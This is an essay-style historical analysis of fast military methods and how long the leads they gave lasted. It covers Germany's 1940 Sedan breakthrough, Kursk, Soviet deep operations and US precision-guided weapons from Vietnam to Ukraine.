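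At 07:30 on 13 May, a French corps commander assured the division holding Sedan that the Germans would need four to six days to bring up guns and ammunition. At 08:15, Guderian's staff issued the order to cross, which they had written overnight, mostly by changing the dates and times in the orders for an earlier war game. Aircraft began bombing at 10:00, and 900 to 1,000 of them attacked in the hour after 15:00. The bombs cut the French division's telephone lines within half an hour. They killed fewer men than first thought, but the French had no fighters or anti-aircraft guns there, and many soldiers hid in their bunkers.

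The infantry paddled across in rubber boats at 16:00. Two of Guderian's three divisions nearly failed to cross. The 2nd Panzer Division got only a few men over, and the 10th lost many of its boats before about a company crossed at 19:30. The 1st Panzer Division, in the centre, had most of the artillery and did better. One of its regiments, under Lieutenant-Colonel Hermann Balck, crossed without the engineers who should have steered the boats, because nobody had told the engineers where to go. Balck's men broke the main French line by 20:30. His battalion commanders wanted to stop, but he thought more men would die taking the same ground the next day, so he kept going. By midnight the corps held a bridgehead six kilometres deep.

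The Germans did not yet have tanks across the Meuse. Their engineers had about 70 metres of bridging equipment left, just enough to span the river, and a hit on any section would have stopped traffic for a long time. They opened the bridge at 02:00. Meanwhile, much of the French division at Sedan and much of the neighbouring division had fled. Many of the men had never seen a German soldier, and some did not stop until Reims, 80 kilometres away.

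French tanks counterattacked on the morning of 14 May. German tanks had reached the village of Bulson at 07:00 without infantry, and they fought the French tanks until about 10:00. Nearby, French tanks came within 30 metres of Balck's men, who had no heavy weapons until two anti-tank guns arrived. Rothbrust thinks the day might have gone differently if the French had attacked an hour earlier. Allied aircraft tried all day to destroy the bridges, which the Germans protected with 171 anti-aircraft guns.

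At 14:00, with French attacks continuing, Guderian decided to turn two divisions west and leave the third, with one extra regiment, to hold the bridgehead. Kleist tried to stop him at 22:30 but gave way after half an hour's argument. The army high command ordered another halt the following night, then relented after Guderian threatened to disobey. Jennings writes that when Guderian's superiors later told him to stop, he described his advance as a "reconnaissance in force". Supplies kept up because the high command had given Kleist extra lorries that could carry 4,800 tons. On 16 May the panzer columns passed streams of retreating French soldiers, drove over their rifles and directed the men to the rear. The columns reached the mouth of the Somme on 20 May.

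After turning west, the Germans reached the coast in six days, covering a straight-line distance of about 230 kilometres, or nearly 40 a day. Napoleon's infantry had averaged 30 kilometres a day on its way to the Danube. As with the Mongols, average speed was only part of the advantage. The French command was also slow to react, and German intelligence officers were astonished that it sent no large reserves towards Sedan in the first five days.

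The drive cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Most of the British troops and many of the French escaped by sea from Dunkirk without their heavy weapons. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Citino puts the number of Allied prisoners at two million.

### Whether there was a blitzkrieg strategy

After 1940 many writers assumed that Germany had prepared for this kind of war, with a mechanised army built for short campaigns and an economy that did not need to arm for a long one. Frieser's research, first published in German in 1995, did much to discredit that idea. According to the publisher's summary of *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (2022), the latest German edition, the leadership expected the fighting to last for years, as in the First World War, and planned the economy accordingly. Many German generals feared disaster. Frieser thinks both sides had sound armies and reasonable plans, and that the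 Germans won because they were better at carrying out and improvising operations.

Rothbrust's account of the preparations supports this. On 27 September 1939, Hitler told his service chiefs that he wanted to attack in the west within a month, though the army had no plan for such an offensive. Its commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, and its chief of staff, Franz Halder, thought the idea might ruin Germany and discussed removing Hitler. Senior officers also judged the infantry far worse than that of 1914. The word "Blitzkrieg" had little official standing either. According to Citino, German military journals usually put it in quotation marks, and *Time* and *Life* did much to spread it.

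A critique of Frieser in the Quarterly Review objects that his account leaves too much to luck. The army trained its officers to seize openings without waiting for permission, so Guderian was doing what his training encouraged when he defied his superiors. He had also argued for massed tanks, surprise and speed in a 1937 book. The critique quotes a memorandum of 9 October 1939 in which Hitler warned that a long war would favour Germany's enemies. Hitler wanted tanks to mass and break through at weak points and to stay out of Belgian towns.

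The memorandum shows that Hitler wanted a short war and had ideas about how to win it, but not that Germany had built its economy or most of its army for one, so Frieser's main finding stands. The objection is more persuasive about how the Germans fought. Krepinevich credits their victory to an operational concept and an organisation that combined tanks, aircraft and radios better than the Allies did, which can be true even without a grand strategy. But the Germans were still working out the method during the campaign. They began mixing tanks and infantry in the same battle groups only after Sedan, where Balck's regiment had fought without tanks. The belief that the method was complete beforehand rests heavily on the British writer Basil Liddell Hart and on Guderian's memoir, as the Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* argues.

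Citino argues that the approach was much older than the tank. Prussia was poor and surrounded by stronger states, so its rulers had wanted wars to be "short and lively" since the seventeenth century. Citino adds that such wars suited a region with short distances, a mild climate and good roads and railways. Most of the Soviet Union, which Germany invaded in 1941, lay outside that region.

### The Soviet Union in 1941

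The Germans overran Yugoslavia and Greece in April 1941 and invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June with about three million men. The Red Army had far more tanks, and its theorists had been writing about fast mechanised offensives for over a decade. But it had broken up its large armoured formations after misreading the Spanish Civil War (Crow, 1985, *An Operational Level Analysis of Soviet Armored Formations in the Deliberate Defense*). Germany's success in France persuaded the Soviets to create 29 new mechanised corps, which they were still forming when the Germans invaded.

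The Soviet army had also neglected defence, which took up only about twenty of the 300 pages in its 1936 field regulations. *Soviet Defensive Tactics at Kursk, July 1943* (Glantz, 1986) describes the results in the summer of 1941, when understrength divisions held fronts of 14 to 20 kilometres with hardly any anti-tank defences and gaps that no gun covered.

German tanks drove through the gaps, passed the Soviet armies on both sides and met behind them, and the infantry marched up to close the ring. By German counts, the invaders took about 300,000 prisoners around Białystok and Minsk, another 300,000 at Smolensk, and more than 600,000 each at Kyiv in September and around Vyazma and Bryansk in October. Citino puts total Soviet casualties by December at four million, including about three million prisoners, far more than France had lost when it collapsed.

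The Soviet Union had more space and more men. Moscow was about 1,000 kilometres from the German starting line, more than four times the distance from Sedan to the sea, and the front grew wider as the Germans moved east. Their lorries could supply the army properly only for the first few hundred kilometres. Beyond that the army depended on railways, and engineers had to convert the Soviet tracks, which had a wider gauge. The leading tanks reached Smolensk, two-thirds of the way to Moscow, in mid-July. The advance on Moscow then paused for more than two months while supplies and infantry caught up and many of the tanks went south to take Kyiv. Halder wrote in his diary in August that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

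The attack on Moscow resumed at the start of October. Autumn rain turned the roads to mud, and severe cold followed. Some German units came within about 30 kilometres of the city. On 5 December the Red Army counterattacked with fresh reserves and pushed them back, in places by more than 100 kilometres. The Germans had destroyed about as large an army as they had planned for, but they did not have the supplies or troops to destroy another that size.

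In 1942 the Germans could mount a major offensive only in the south. They reached the Caucasus and the Volga, but the Red Army surrounded their Sixth Army at Stalingrad that November. Germany lost 22 divisions and more than 209,000 men killed or captured in the defeat, according to *Mine and Countermine Operations in the Battle of Kursk* (Remson and Anderson, 2000). The German method could still win battles, as it did in March 1943, when Manstein counterattacked overextended Soviet forces and recaptured Kharkiv.

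### Kursk

Manstein's success left a bulge of Soviet-held territory around the city of Kursk, about 265 kilometres from north to south and 120 deep. The Germans planned to attack it from both ends and meet in the middle, trapping the Soviet armies inside. The plan was so obvious that Marshal Georgy Zhukov predicted it to Stalin on 8 April 1943, a week before Hitler approved it. Hitler then postponed the attack from May to July, mainly to wait for more of the new Tiger and Panther tanks, and Soviet troops used the time to dig defences.

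They built a defence designed to take away the attacker's speed. Glantz's figures show how much had changed in two years.

| Soviet rifle division in defence | Summer 1941 | Kursk, July 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of front | 14–20 km | 6–9 km |
| Depth | 3–5 km | 5–8 km |
| Guns and mortars per km of front | 3 | 18–30 |
| Mines per km of front | few | about 1,500 anti-tank and 1,700 anti-personnel |

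Each division had nine to twelve anti-tank strongpoints, while infantry and artillery covered the minefields with fire. A second belt of trenches, held by more divisions, lay ten to fifteen kilometres behind the first. Germans who broke through the first belt had to regroup and move their artillery forward before they could attack the next. Each belt at Kursk therefore gave the Soviets more time to bring up reserves, time that the French had lacked at Sedan.

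The Germans massed their armour as they had in 1940, concentrating about 70 per cent of their eastern-front tank units on 14 per cent of the front's length. Remson and Anderson put the German force at more than 900,000 men and 2,700 tanks. The Soviets had 1.3 million men and 3,500 tanks and self-propelled guns, with another 573,000 men and about 1,550 tanks in reserve.

The attack began on 5 July. In the north, German infantry went first to open a path for the tanks. They got through the first belt, attacked the second on 7 July and were stuck by the next day, after advancing about twelve kilometres. Manstein, who commanded in the south, was short of infantry and led with masses of 50 to 100 tanks. His troops broke the second belt on 7 July and reached the third on 9 July, but by the next day they had almost stopped. They advanced about 35 kilometres in all. On 12 July the Soviets opened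 their own offensive north of the bulge and counterattacked in the south with a tank army at Prokhorovka, where they lost many more tanks than the Germans did. Hitler called off the attack the next day, partly because British and American troops had landed in Sicily. By 23 July the southern attackers were back where they had started.

It is hard to tell how much the defences decided Kursk, because the Soviets had about twice as many men and tanks as the Germans once their reserve joined in. But having more tanks had not prevented the Soviet defeats of 1941. Manstein's attack advanced about three times as far as the northern one, so massed tanks still had some effect. Crow concludes that the Soviets prepared superbly but fought less well. Kursk was still the first big German summer offensive of the war that failed to break through, and Germany never regained the initiative in the east.

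### The Red Army's own deep operations

Soviet officers' pre-war idea of "deep battle" was to break the enemy line with infantry and artillery, then send tanks and motorised troops far into the rear before the enemy could form a new line. The Red Army abolished its failed mechanised corps in July 1941, rebuilt its large armoured formations in 1942 and began to form tank armies that winter.

It also solved the supply problem that had hurt the Germans, with a great deal of American help. By mid-1943, American and British aid had provided some 183,000 trucks and jeeps. By the end of the war, according to Remson and Anderson, two of every three Soviet army trucks were American. These vehicles carried fuel and shells to tanks that had broken through.

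The best example was the Soviet offensive in Belarus in June 1944. The Soviets deceived the German command into expecting the main attack further south, where the Germans kept most of their panzer divisions. On 22 June, three years after the German invasion, the Red Army broke through in several places at once. Its tanks took Minsk on 3 July and trapped about 100,000 Germans east of the city. The German army group lost more than 25 divisions, and by late August the Soviets had advanced more than 500 kilometres. In January 1945 Soviet tank armies drove about 500 kilometres from the Vistula to the Oder in three weeks. Their daily pace was slower than Guderian's in 1940, but they went about twice as far.

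The Red Army relied on much heavier artillery than the German army did and left fewer decisions to junior officers, but it could now do to the Germans what they had done to it.

### Why Germany could not stay ahead

The Red Army's improvement explains the German defeats at Kursk and afterwards better than it explains the halt before Moscow in December 1941, when Soviet armour was still in disarray and little foreign aid had arrived. The Germans failed at Moscow mainly because they had overreached. Their planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would collapse within months. Hitler, like Napoleon, kept adding enemies before he had finished with the last, and he declared war on the United States six days after the Soviet counterattack began. German treatment of prisoners also gave Soviet soldiers strong reason not to surrender. About two million of those captured in 1941 had died by the following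 February, mostly of hunger, disease and shootings.

The Allies' greater production made it very hard for Germany to recover from that failure. By the usual national totals, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together built about 58,000 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942 and Germany about 9,000, a ratio of more than six to one. Germany nearly doubled its output in 1943, which cut the ratio to about three and a half to one. The Allies still built about 147,000 aircraft that year to Germany's 25,000, almost six to one. By then Germany also had to keep about two-thirds of its fighters at home against Allied bombers. In the first half of 1943 the German army shrank by 100,000 men, while the Red Army grew by a million.

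Economic strength does not fully explain the outcome of these campaigns. Britain and France had a larger combined economy than Germany in 1940, yet France lost in six weeks. In 1942 the Soviet Union built more than two and a half times as many tanks as Germany, although the Germans had overrun much of Soviet industry and controlled most of the factories on the continent. Output mattered most when a campaign lasted longer than the Germans had planned, because their advantage lay in winning before the enemy could replace its losses. Overreach therefore seems the most important cause of Germany's defeat. It turned the short campaigns that Germany was good at into a long war that favoured its enemies, and the Red Army used the extra time to learn.

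Germany's lead lasted a little under four years, from the invasion of Poland in September 1939 to the Battle of Kursk in 1943. That fits Krepinevich's judgement that the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States caught up within a few years. Against the Soviet Union alone, the lead lasted about two years. At its widest, in late 1942, German-held territory stretched from the Atlantic coast of France to the Volga. Germany surrendered unconditionally in May 1945 and lost about a quarter of its 1937 territory to Poland and the Soviet Union. The four main Allies occupied the rest and formally abolished Prussia in 1947. The occupied territory became two separate states in 1949.

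## Precision-guided weapons, 1972 to 2026

American pilots in Vietnam had as much trouble destroying the Thanh Hoa Bridge, which carried most of the supplies going south from Hanoi, as Allied pilots had with the German bridges at Sedan in 1940. Between 1965 and 1968 they flew about 870 sorties against it and lost eleven aircraft without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972 fourteen F-4 fighters attacked it with 24 laser-guided bombs and some unguided ones, and knocked one end of the bridge off its support.

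Guided weapons were almost thirty years old by 1972. A German radio-guided bomb had sunk the Italian battleship *Roma* in 1943. The United States was the first country to build its way of fighting around guided weapons, and between 1991 and 2003 it used them to win four campaigns quickly and with few losses. It was much less successful at turning those victories into lasting control.

### How the bombs work

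A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit attached. Someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and a sensor in the bomb's nose picks up the reflected light. The sensor has four quarters. If one receives more light than the others, the bomb is off course, and its fins turn until all four receive equal light. The pilot only has to release the bomb inside a cone-shaped region above the target. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) puts the width of that region at about 6,000 feet for the first model, measured 12,000 feet up. Cloud, smoke or dust can hide the laser spot, and the bomb then misses.

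Satellite guidance removed that weakness. The American kit, the Joint Direct Attack Munition or JDAM, contains instruments that track the bomb's movement and a Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver. The receiver times signals from at least four satellites to locate the bomb to within a few metres, and fins steer it to coordinates the crew has entered. It works at night and through cloud, but if the coordinates are wrong, the bomb will accurately hit the wrong place. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five of these bombs, killing three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency.

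Air forces measure accuracy by the circular error probable, C, which is the radius of the circle around the aim-point inside which half the bombs land. Let R be the distance within which a bomb destroys its target. If the misses scatter around the aim-point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, one bomb has a chance of 1 − 2^(−(R/C)²) of landing close enough. The chance that n bombs all miss is 2^(−n(R/C)²), which falls to one half when n = (C/R)². Halving C therefore cuts the number of bombs needed by three quarters.

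Watts puts the lethal radius of a 2,000-pound bomb at up to 20 feet against most targets. The table applies the formula to that radius and to accuracy figures from his account.

| Method | Typical miss (C) | Chance that one bomb is close enough | Bombs for an even chance | Bombs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dive-bombing over North Vietnam, 1965–68 | 500 ft | 0.1% | 625 | about 2,080 |
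| F-16 with a bombing computer, from high altitude, 1991 | 127 ft | 1.7% | about 40 | about 134 |
| Satellite-guided bomb, Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 20 ft | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| Laser-guided bomb | 10 ft | 94% | 1 | 1 |

In combat, the advantage of guided weapons was far smaller than the ratio in the table's first row. About 15 per cent of the early laser-guided bombs did not guide at all, which lowers the chance of a hit with one bomb to about 80 per cent. Many targets are also larger than a single tank or bridge pier, and a bomb that misses one truck may hit another. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) cites a Pentagon panel's finding that in 1991 a ton of guided weapons typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. Even that smaller advantage meant fewer aircraft, less fuel and fewer crews at risk.

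### The Soviet idea

In the Cold War the Soviet army planned to beat NATO with successive waves of armour, a method that had worked against Germany in 1944. The American defence research agency DARPA began a project called Assault Breaker in 1978 to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. An airborne radar would detect moving vehicles far behind the lines, and a missile would release small guided weapons above them. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown that this could work.

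Marshal Ogarkov called this kind of system a reconnaissance-strike complex, in which automated command connected wide-area sensors to guided weapons almost in real time. Soviet theorists estimated each shot would have a 60 to 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, at depths ten times greater than in the Second World War. Ogarkov thought ordinary explosives would come close to nuclear weapons in effect. According to the Department of Defense's *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), the Russians called the short-range version, which used weapons such as artillery, a reconnaissance-fire complex.

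The Soviet Union could not build much of this because its computers were up to a decade behind American ones. In the late 1980s, Andrew Marshall, director of the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, took up the idea. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Marshall and his colleagues turned it into a general theory of military revolutions, with blitzkrieg as one of the earlier examples.

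Watts classifies a precision strike as long-range or short-range by whether the attacker needs a network to supply target information during the attack, not by how far the weapon flies. On the first night of the 1991 war, an F-117 stealth aircraft hit Baghdad's main telephone exchange. Watts counts this as short-range because planners had located the building and assigned the pilot's mission beforehand, much as they did for bomber crews in 1944. A missile that must follow a moving ship needs fresh information during its flight. Many countries can now make or buy weapons for strikes like the one on the exchange, but very few can guide a missile to a moving ship this way.

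### Linebacker, 1972

President Nixon resumed heavy bombing of North Vietnam in the spring of 1972, after a North Vietnamese army of more than 100,000 men invaded the South. The main air campaign, Linebacker, ran from May to October. The Air Force had only six laser pods that let an aircraft aim its own bombs over the best-defended areas, and lost two of them in July. Even so, its aircraft destroyed more than a hundred bridges. On 10 June they wrecked the three generators of a hydroelectric plant without breaching its dam.

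Krepinevich argued in The National Interest that the Gulf War was not yet a revolution, because about 9,000 laser-guided bombs fell in Linebacker, roughly as many as in 1991. The comparison holds up, since Watts's figures for the American services in the Gulf add up to 9,243. But the forces using the bombs had changed more than the bombs themselves. The Gulf bombs fell in 43 days, about four times as many a day as in Linebacker, and many came from aircraft that could find and hit targets alone at night.

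The Air Force had laser-guided bombs for nearly twenty years before giving them a central role. The general who had commanded the Linebacker strikes moved to Europe and pointed out that darkness or bad weather would make lasers useless there for most of the year. The new F-16 had a computer that placed ordinary bombs well in practice, but only from low altitude, where guns and small missiles could reach the plane. Watts, who flew F-4s in Vietnam, also blames the pilots' culture. Squadrons respected the pilot who could drop bombs most accurately by hand, and the laser made that skill less valuable.

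### Four quick victories, 1991 to 2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States began bombing on 17 January 1991, launched a ground attack on 24 February and ended it after a hundred hours. Less than eight per cent of the munitions from American aircraft were guided, but those guided weapons did a large share of the damage. The F-117s flew two per cent of the sorties and struck 40 per cent of the strategic targets. An official air-power survey put their hit rate at 80 per cent, though congressional auditors later argued that it might have been as low as 55 per cent.

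The network was still incomplete. American aircraft had virtually no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when a crew nearby saw one fire. Weather also caused 22 of the 42 laser-guided bombs that F-117s released on the second day to miss. That experience led to the JDAM, which was first used in combat in 1999.

| Campaign | Length | Guided share of American air munitions | Aircraft lost to enemy fire (excluding helicopters and drones) |
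|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 43 days | under 8% | 38 (whole coalition) |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 78 days | about a third | 2 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | first 176 days | nearly 60% | 0 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 days | over 60% | 1 |

In the Kosovo war, NATO bombed Yugoslavia until its president, Slobodan Milošević, withdrew his forces from the province. NATO did not invade on the ground and lost no one to enemy fire. The bombing had much less effect on the Yugoslav army, which hid its vehicles and put out decoys. NATO claimed to have hit about 120 tanks, but an American team that searched the province afterwards found 14 wrecks.

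In Afghanistan a few hundred American special forces soldiers joined local militias opposed to the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed most of the country and sheltered al-Qaeda. The Americans called in bombs from aircraft overhead. The campaign began on 7 October 2001, and by 7 December the Taliban had lost Kabul and their last stronghold, Kandahar.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 came closest to the Soviet idea. When a sandstorm began on 25 March, Iraqi commanders moved their tanks, apparently thinking that aircraft could not see them. American radar aircraft tracked the vehicles through the dust, and bombers destroyed many of them with JDAMs. The Al-Nida Division of the Republican Guard shrank from 13,000 soldiers to about 1,000, mostly through desertion, before it met any American ground troops. On 7 April the Americans received a report that Saddam Hussein was in a building in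 Baghdad. They took 35 minutes to check the report, approve the attack and send coordinates to a bomber, and the bombs landed 12 minutes later. The system had cut the time between a report and an explosion to 47 minutes, but the report was wrong. Saddam survived, and Human Rights Watch found that the strike had killed 18 civilians.

### What won the Gulf War

The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputed the view, common in the 1990s, that the 1991 Gulf War proved technology now decided wars. In "Victory Misunderstood" (*International Security*, 1996), he set out to explain why the coalition lost so few soldiers. About 240 died in action, fewer than one in 3,000, which was less than a twentieth of the German rate in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940.

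Biddle argued that bombing could not fully explain the light losses, because some 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived it and many of their crews fought. He argued that better tanks could not fully explain them either, since US Marines in older tanks and thinly armoured vehicles also had very light losses. He looked closely at a battle on 26 February known as 73 Easting, after a line on the map. In a sandstorm that kept most aircraft away, an American troop with nine tanks used unguided shells to destroy 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes and lost none of its own.

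The Iraqis there belonged to the Republican Guard, their best force, but they made basic mistakes. They had piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in, which marked their positions without stopping a shell. They had no outposts far enough forward to warn them. American crews had heat-sensing sights that worked through the dust and guns that killed at long range, so each mistake was fatal. When Biddle corrected the Iraqi errors or took away the American equipment in computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose steeply. He concluded that technology had multiplied the effect of the difference in skill, and that the same weapons would have achieved much less against a competent enemy.

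*International Security* printed two replies in 1997. Daryl Press doubted that the combination was necessary, because the Iraqis were so outclassed that the coalition might have won with similarly low losses even with fewer advantages. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that one simulated battle could not support such a general theory, and that Biddle had underestimated the damage that more than five weeks of bombing had done to the Iraqis' will to fight.

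Later wars gave both sides some support. The collapse of the Al-Nida Division fits what Mahnken and Watts said about morale. The survival of tanks in Kosovo and the battle in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley in March 2002 fit Biddle's view. American sensors had searched the valley beforehand, but by Biddle's later account they had found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions that the infantry then ran into. Biddle's case is the stronger on ground combat, but it is harder to apply to bridges and power stations, which cannot take cover.

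### After the armies collapsed

The most limited of these wars had the most lasting results. In 1991 the coalition fought to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Kuwait is still independent. But Saddam stayed in power, and American and British aircraft patrolled Iraqi skies for twelve years to contain him. NATO also achieved its aim in Kosovo. Serbian rule did not return, and Kosovo declared independence in 2008, though Serbia does not recognise it.

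In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to replace its government. Baghdad fell in three weeks, and about 140 Americans had died by 1 May. Insurgents then fought with roadside bombs, snipers and suicide attacks. By the time American troops left in December 2011, nearly 4,500 had died. In 2014 Islamic State took Mosul, Iraq's second city, and American forces returned.

The Taliban recovered more completely. They had lost their government in two months, but their leaders found refuge in Pakistan and rebuilt the movement. The Americans became very good at finding and killing individual commanders. In May 2016 a drone strike killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, and within days the movement chose Hibatullah Akhundzada to replace him. Akhundzada was still leader on 15 August 2021, when the Taliban entered Kabul as the last American troops were leaving. About 2,400 American military personnel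 and many times more Afghans had died in the war.

Guided weapons still worked in both countries, but they can only destroy targets that someone has identified, and insurgents among civilians are hard to identify. Watts argued in 2007 that American strength had pushed opponents towards ambushes and terrorism, or towards nuclear weapons that might deter an attack. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and the United States has never attacked the country with the guided weapons it used to defeat Iraq.

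### The slow spread, then the fast one

In the early 1990s many American analysts expected other powers to copy long-range precision strike quickly. In 2013 Watts still called it a virtual American monopoly. He argued that other countries had less need of it because they did not fight wars on the far side of the world, and that they found the network much harder to build than the guided bombs. Russia completed its own satellite navigation system in 1995 but could not afford to replace the satellites as they failed, and did not have a full set again until 2011.

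Short-range guided weapons spread much earlier. Egyptian missiles sank an Israeli destroyer in 1967, and Egyptian infantry used wire-guided missiles against Israeli tanks in 1973. Soviet aircraft were firing laser-guided missiles in Afghanistan by the late 1980s. The American monopoly therefore covered only the ability to find distant targets and hit large numbers of them day after day.

Accuracy became cheap once several countries had navigation satellites. Watts describes an American kit, with a target price under $3,000, that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. At a range of 30 kilometres, it cuts the typical miss from 260 metres to 30, and the shell is lethal within 50 metres. By the same formula as before, a 50 percent chance of a hit takes 27 ordinary shells or one with the kit. Watts expected groups such as Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, to acquire guided weapons,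 and Hezbollah had already hit an Israeli warship with a missile in 2006. In 2020 Iran hit an American air base in Iraq with ballistic missiles, and more than a hundred soldiers suffered brain injuries. In March 2024 the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, killed three sailors on a cargo ship with an anti-ship ballistic missile.

China was the rival that mattered most. When it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and China could do little about them. China then built a missile force to threaten such ships and their bases. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese armed forces counted about 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range missiles, enough to threaten every American base in Japan and, with the longer-range ones, Guam. China also finished its own satellite navigation system in 2020. The Diplomat's *Precision Strike Technology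 Goes Global* (2013) judged that guided weapons had let the United States intervene where it wished for two decades, and that their spread might be ending this where China was concerned. Nobody has fired a ballistic missile at a carrier in war, so it is unknown how well the Chinese network would track a moving ship.

### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first long war in which both sides had large numbers of guided weapons. At first, though, Ukraine wore the Russians down mainly with massed artillery, according to the analysts Franz-Stefan Gady and Michael Kofman, quoted in *Reconnaissance-Strike Tactics* (Friedman, 2024). Western guided rockets hit Russian ammunition depots and headquarters hard in the summer of 2022, but the Russians moved the depots out of range and turned to jamming.

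GPS signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out. Iraq tried this in 2003, and American aircraft destroyed its six jammers, one of them with a GPS-guided bomb. Russia had far more jammers, and Ukraine had no comparable air force to hunt them. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur shell, which steers by satellite, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when it first arrived and six per cent of the time six weeks later. Jamming also reduced the accuracy of guided rockets and of the JDAM bombs that Ukraine received. JDAMs had performed well after losing the signal in earlier wars, but a bomb that never gets a good satellite fix must rely on its own instruments, whose errors grow during the flight.

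The most common guided weapon in Ukraine is now a small drone that a pilot steers into its target through a video link. It can cost a few hundred dollars. Scharre (2026), an American defence analyst, reports that Ukraine makes four million drones a year and that drones cause most Russian casualties. Both armies jam the video links and have found ways around the jamming. Many Ukrainian drones can fly the last few hundred metres alone if they lose contact. Longer-range ones can travel up to 600 miles without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures.

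Other drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. The US Army tested a missile on the same principle in the 1990s. In a simulated battle in 1998, it ranked second only to the Apache helicopter at destroying tanks. The Army cancelled it anyway, and armies took up the idea only a quarter of a century later, when they needed it.

Watts's 2007 judgement that guided weapons favoured the attacker held while only one side had them. In Ukraine, drones detect almost any force that gathers near the front, and other drones or shells reach it within minutes, so neither army can easily mass enough troops to break through. Both sides now have a cheap form of the reconnaissance-fire complex that Soviet officers had imagined, and it has helped to make advances very slow.

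### How long the lead lasted, and what it rested on

The American lead is better dated from 1991 than from 1972, when laser-guided bombs first shaped a campaign, because the Air Force neglected them in between. The lead over China in the waters near its coast was shrinking by 2013 and had probably gone by the late 2010s, so it lasted about 25 years. Russia took a little longer to show in battle that it could jam guided weapons and mass-produce its own. The United States still has an advantage over weaker states, but a smaller one, judging by the damage Iranian missiles did to its bases and aircraft in the Gulf in the 2026 war.

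Such a long gap is unusual. Scharre cites a study by Biddle of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which opponents' weapons were on average less than three years apart in age. The lead lasted more because rivals were weak than because they could not discover its secrets. The Soviet Union, which had the strongest reason to copy the system, ceased to exist in December 1991. Russia was too poor to compete for the next decade, and China began far behind.

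America's position as the only superpower owed even more to the Soviet collapse. The Gulf War came ten months before the collapse, but it already depended on the Soviet retreat. Moscow voted for the UN resolution that authorised force, and the United States could ship an armoured corps from Germany to Saudi Arabia because it no longer feared an attack in Europe. The war also depended on allies. Saudi Arabia opened its ports and airfields for more than five months before the fighting began, and other governments paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. The American economy supported all this. It could sustain more than 40 per cent of the world's military spending by 2010, and could keep launching navigation satellites at about $90 million each, including the rocket.

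The credit cannot be divided exactly. Guided weapons greatly reduced the losses, above all in lives, from using American power, and that probably made presidents readier to use it. The best evidence that they did not create that power comes from Vietnam. In 1972 the United States dropped about as many laser-guided bombs as it would in 1991, against an enemy that the Soviet Union and China were still supplying. The bombs helped stop an invasion and bring about a peace agreement in January 1973, but North Vietnam took Saigon 27 months later.

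## Why some military leads lasted and others did not

The American lead in precision weapons lasted about 25 years. That was more than six times as long as Germany's lead in armoured warfare, but only about a hundredth as long as the steppe's lead in cavalry. The table lists the main cases from longest lead to shortest. Spain comes last because its lead over the Aztec and Inca empires has no end date, as both fell before they could catch up.

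| Who led | Source of speed | Length of lead | What it won | How long the gains lasted | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steppe peoples, as a group | Horse archers with grass-fed spare horses | About 2,500 years, to the 1750s | Plunder, tribute, at times whole empires | Mongol rule ended in Iran in 1335 and in China in 1368 | Qing supply depots, helped by Zunghar civil war and smallpox |
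| Portugal in the Indian Ocean | Armed sailing ships | About 100 years | Ports and protection money | Malacca: 130 years | Dutch and English ships |
| Industrial Europe in Africa and Asia | Steamers, railways, telegraphs | 60 to 100 years, from about 1840 | Most of Africa, much of Asia | Mostly gone by the late 1970s | Spread of modern arms and guerrilla tactics, exhaustion after two world wars |
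| United States | Guided weapons and the networks behind them | About 25 years, from 1991 | Kuwait freed, Serbian rule ended in Kosovo, governments overthrown in Kabul and Baghdad | Kuwait and Kosovo: to the present; Kabul: 20 years | Chinese missiles, Russian jamming, cheap drones |
| Prussia | Railway mobilisation under a General Staff | About 20 years | A united Germany, Alsace and part of Lorraine | Alsace: 47 years; a single German state: longer | Rivals copied the staff and the timetables |
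| Napoleonic France | Army corps on separate roads | About 10 years | Much of western and central Europe | Under 10 years | Rivals copied the corps and avoided battle with Napoleon |
| Germany, 1939–43 | Tanks, aircraft and radio | Under 4 years | Most of continental Europe | Under 6 years | Soviet defences and tank armies, Allied production |
| Spain in Mexico and Peru | Horses, small warships, surprise | No end date | Two empires | About 300 years | Settlers broke away in the 1820s |

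The length of a military lead did not reliably determine how long its gains lasted. Germany held Alsace for more than twice as long as Prussia's railway lead had lasted. Napoleon took far more land but lost it about as soon as his rivals caught up.

### Are leads getting shorter?

Krepinevich argued in The National Interest that leads had become "increasingly short-lived" and that no single power had held a prolonged monopoly in the previous two centuries. He drew general lessons from as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century but did not measure each lead. In his view, leads are short because armed forces know how much they can lose by falling behind. France was slow to respond to the longbow, but after Napoleon's time major powers quickly copied or offset innovations.

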